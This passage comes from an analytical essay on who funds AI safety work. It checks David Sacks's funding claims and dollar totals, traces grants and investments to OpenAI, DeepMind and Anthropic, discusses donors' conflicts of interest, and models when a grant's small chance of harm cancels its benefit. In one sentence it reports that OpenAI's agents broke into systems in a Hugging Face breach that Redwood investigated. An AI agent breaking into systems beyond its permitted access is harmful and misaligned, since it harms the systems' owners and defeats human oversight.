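Scientific societies have paid for similar fellowships since the 1970s, however, and each congressional office decides whom to accept and what work to give them. Many offices can't afford to hire a specialist. Fellows don't have to agree with the foundation, though a programme can affect policy just by choosing people who already consider catastrophic AI risk important. A fair test would compare bills and questions from offices that got a fellow with those from offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

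### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a $1 billion campaign had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed a network of effective altruist donors, particularly Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks.

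The gap is real but much older than Sacks implied. The polling company Ipsos published similar figures in January 2022, with 78% in China and 35% in the United States, before ChatGPT was released and before the FTX Future Fund opened. American opinion had become slightly more favourable by the time he complained about it.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which aren't the fears the billionaires talk about. Open Philanthropy said it saw enormous potential in AI and supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. Tuna has compared AI to nuclear power. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, she argues that early accidents led to rules that stalled the American nuclear industry for decades, and that more thoughtful regulation before the accidents might have left more room for innovation.

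Sacks took his figures from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years tracking the donors. She says the donors created the movement from the top down. But according to Reletter's *AI PANIC*, her newsletter also says that years of warnings about human extinction "failed to resonate with the public". If so, those warnings can't explain much of the public's distrust. They could still have influenced politicians and journalists, a more plausible result of the spending.

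### What the funding totals include

In 2023 Weiss-Blatt estimated that effective altruist donors had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014, according to Techdirt's *2023*. Her estimate rose to more than $1 billion by 2025 and to nearly $3 billion in her map of October 2026.

Her 2023 figure looks about right. By the end of that year, Open Philanthropy had given $336 million to AI safety, Tallinn's fund about $53 million, the FTX Future Fund about $32 million and Musk $10 million. These add up to $431 million, not counting several smaller donors.

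A total of nearly $3 billion is harder to reach. The yearly estimates for 2024 to 2026 add between $1 billion and $1.4 billion, bringing the total to between $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion. Those estimates already include a guess at Coefficient's unpublished grants and everything donors planned for the rest of 2026. Even with Buterin's cryptocurrency at its full paper value of $665 million, the total is only between $2.1 billion and $2.5 billion. A total near $3 billion probably also includes other kinds of money, such as promised grants, political spending, or support for effective altruist groups that only partly work on AI.

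A report by the Bull Moose Project, an American political group, claims even larger sums. It says a network centred on Coefficient has already spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes these figures from the New York Post. Moskovitz and Tuna had given a little over $4 billion to *all* causes by late 2025, so the $5.9 billion almost certainly includes a large amount of global health funding, which has nothing to do with AI.

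### Donations to OpenAI

Torres told Hendrix that the people warning about AI are largely responsible for the race to build it, and said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get founded and funded. The effect of an idea can't be measured against what would have happened without it, but some of the donors' money went directly to AI companies, and that money is easier to trace.

In 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million, spread evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from the extra funding. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he could argue for safety. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

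Open Philanthropy's grant was a large share of what OpenAI raised from donors. OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160m commitment* (2026) also implies that Musk gave about $40 million. The grant was therefore a little over a fifth of the donations, and Musk gave almost a third. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so donors mattered much more to OpenAI's survival in its first few years than to what it built later.

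Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023, she and three other directors removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and Toner left the board. People with ties to Open Philanthropy had formal power over OpenAI, but they lost it the first time they used it in a serious dispute. They may have had some influence on OpenAI's safety work before then, but outsiders can't easily tell.

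Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he feared that Google, which had just bought DeepMind, would control advanced AI. His gift was intended to make AI safer, but it helped create a new competitor in AI development. He later concluded that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and sued it in 2024. By then he had founded his own AI company, xAI, partly because he was disappointed with OpenAI.

### Investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

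Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Shapira, who helped judge the 2026 applications to Tallinn's fund, says Tallinn is now one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Moskovitz also invested in the 2021 round. Macroscopic, the Swiss nonprofit, took part in that round and the next one, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Bankman-Fried's companies put about $500 million into the later round, in 2022, far more than his Future Fund gave to AI safety. FTX's managers sold those shares to repay creditors.

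The case for investing starts from the belief that somebody will build advanced AI anyway. If so, it might help to have at least one leading company run by people who worry about the danger. Such a company can study the most capable models, test safety methods in real products and show governments what is possible. Tuna said the couple's early support for OpenAI and Anthropic came "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money".

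The argument against investing in a safety-focused AI company is that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. If Anthropic releases a better model, OpenAI and Google have a reason to release theirs sooner and test them less. In 2023 Tallinn told the news site Semafor that he was glad to have a company focused on safety, but that it also spread the technology further. He thought his strategy of investing in AI companies to make them safer had not worked.

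Safety research can speed up AI without any investment in a company. In 2017, Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method for training AI systems on human preferences, because they wanted a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down. People compare pairs of a system's outputs, a second model is trained to predict which one they will prefer, and the system is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method later turned rambling language models into assistants that followed instructions, and helped make ChatGPT a success. Christiano has argued that the effect on the pace of AI was small because companies would soon have found something similar without him.

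People can also take what they learn to other work. In *casebash's Shortform*, casebash discusses three people who left a group concerned with AI risk for work that speeds up AI, and says their move weakens the case for funding that group. A donor who pays for training has even less control over what people do next. A fellow who joins an AI company might work on safety for a year and then move to a team that makes models more capable.

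### Conflicts of interest

A donor who owns part of an AI company may profit from the behaviour their grants are meant to prevent. Forbes estimated Moskovitz's Anthropic stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025, when recent deals had valued the company at $183 billion to about $350 billion. At Anthropic's November 2026 value of roughly $1.5 trillion, the same stake would be worth about $2 billion to $4 billion, before accounting for any shares sold or dilution from new ones.

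Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. They have never owned shares in OpenAI. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any significant return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The move is an improvement because the couple shouldn't get richer if Anthropic does well, but their philanthropy would still have more to spend. A grantmaker might therefore hesitate to support a campaign for strict regulation that could cost the couple's causes a billion dollars.

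The stake could also make it awkward to fund criticism of Anthropic's rivals. Coefficient supports Redwood, which investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach. Stan gives no sign that the Anthropic shares affected that work, and OpenAI's agents did break in. But anyone who owns Anthropic shares could gain from a report that embarrasses OpenAI. The easiest way to deal with this conflict is to disclose it in the report.

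SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, has a more direct conflict. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder and sits in on Anthropic's board meetings as an observer, and an Anthropic researcher is on SaferAI's advisory board. The article found no published conflict-of-interest policy. It mentions three downgrades, which suggests that the ratings aren't simply favours, but readers still can't tell whether a more independent group would have been harsher.

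Personal ties can matter as much as shares. METR, which tests companies' models, began inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and several of its staff came from leading AI companies or from Coefficient. Christiano's spouse was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient when Transformer published its article. People in a small field inevitably know each other, and several told Transformer that they generally handle these conflicts in good faith. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient but still published the criticism, so dependence on a donor doesn't always keep people quiet.

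Donors' investments also tie safety funding to the share prices of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of money invested in AI. He asked several people how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One relayed a guess of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI system, but thought the probability was higher. If half of a donor's fortune is in AI shares, such a crash would cut the fortune by about 40%.

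Another person Chen asked suggested that this might be acceptable, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI stalled. Conversely, if AI advances quickly, the donor becomes richer just when safety research is most urgent, which is an argument for keeping the shares. That argument works only if the donor is willing to sell and spend the money then, and if owning the shares hasn't changed the donor's mind about what to fund.

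### How a small chance of harm can cancel the benefit

Suppose a donor believes that a grant has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in a million. There is also some chance that it helps a company build dangerous systems sooner and raises the risk by six in a million. If p is the chance of the benefit b, and q is the chance of the harm h, the expected reduction in risk is:

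$$p\,b - q\,h$$

| Chance of harm | Expected reduction in risk, per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 2% | 0.48 |
| 5% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 15% | −0.30 (the risk goes up) |

If the grant has a 10% chance of doing harm, it is six times as likely to help as to hurt, but its average effect is still zero because the harm would be six times as large as the benefit. A donor who ignored the possible harm would have considered it an excellent grant.

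A donation that speeds up AI can do much more harm than good, because it takes time away from everyone who works on safety. At $100,000 a year, $1 million pays for ten years of one person's research. With about 1,100 people in the field, bringing dangerous AI forward by 3.3 days loses the same amount of research. For a $5,000 donation, the benefit is canceled if dangerous AI arrives 24 minutes sooner.

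However, an ordinary safety grant is unlikely to speed up AI by that much. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on making AI more capable. If $300 billion buys a year of progress, $1 million buys less than two minutes. To cancel its own benefit, a dollar of safety research would have to speed up AI about 2,700 times as much as a dollar of the companies' spending. Most research on testing models or explaining their behaviour surely doesn't, though an occasional discovery like Christiano's might.

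The 2017 grant to OpenAI is much harder to judge. The $30 million could have paid independent researchers for 300 person-years of work, which a field of 1,100 people does in 3.3 months. Suppose OpenAI's existence brought advanced AI forward by two years, which is only a guess. If the grant was responsible for about 14% of that acceleration, the field would have lost 3.3 months, or as much research as the grant could have bought. The grant made up over a fifth of OpenAI's donations, so 14% is not absurd, but other donors or Microsoft might have replaced the money.

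This calculation treats every year of safety research as equally valuable. If researchers learn much more from powerful systems than from weak ones, they would have lost less from getting those systems early. The calculation also leaves out anything that Karnofsky achieved on the board. But it shows why a donor who hopes for leverage should worry that it can multiply harm as well as good. If a $30 million gift to an AI company attracts $270 million from others and the company makes the world more dangerous, the donor has helped to do ten times as much harm as the gift would have done alone.

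*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) includes "Might the research cause harm?" among its questions for judging whether a research project is worth supporting. Before approving a grant, grantmakers could write down the percentage chance of harm they expect and what they would do if the harm began to appear. If the money went to a company, they could rarely do much, since a donor can't take back a grant and a small shareholder can't stop a product launch.
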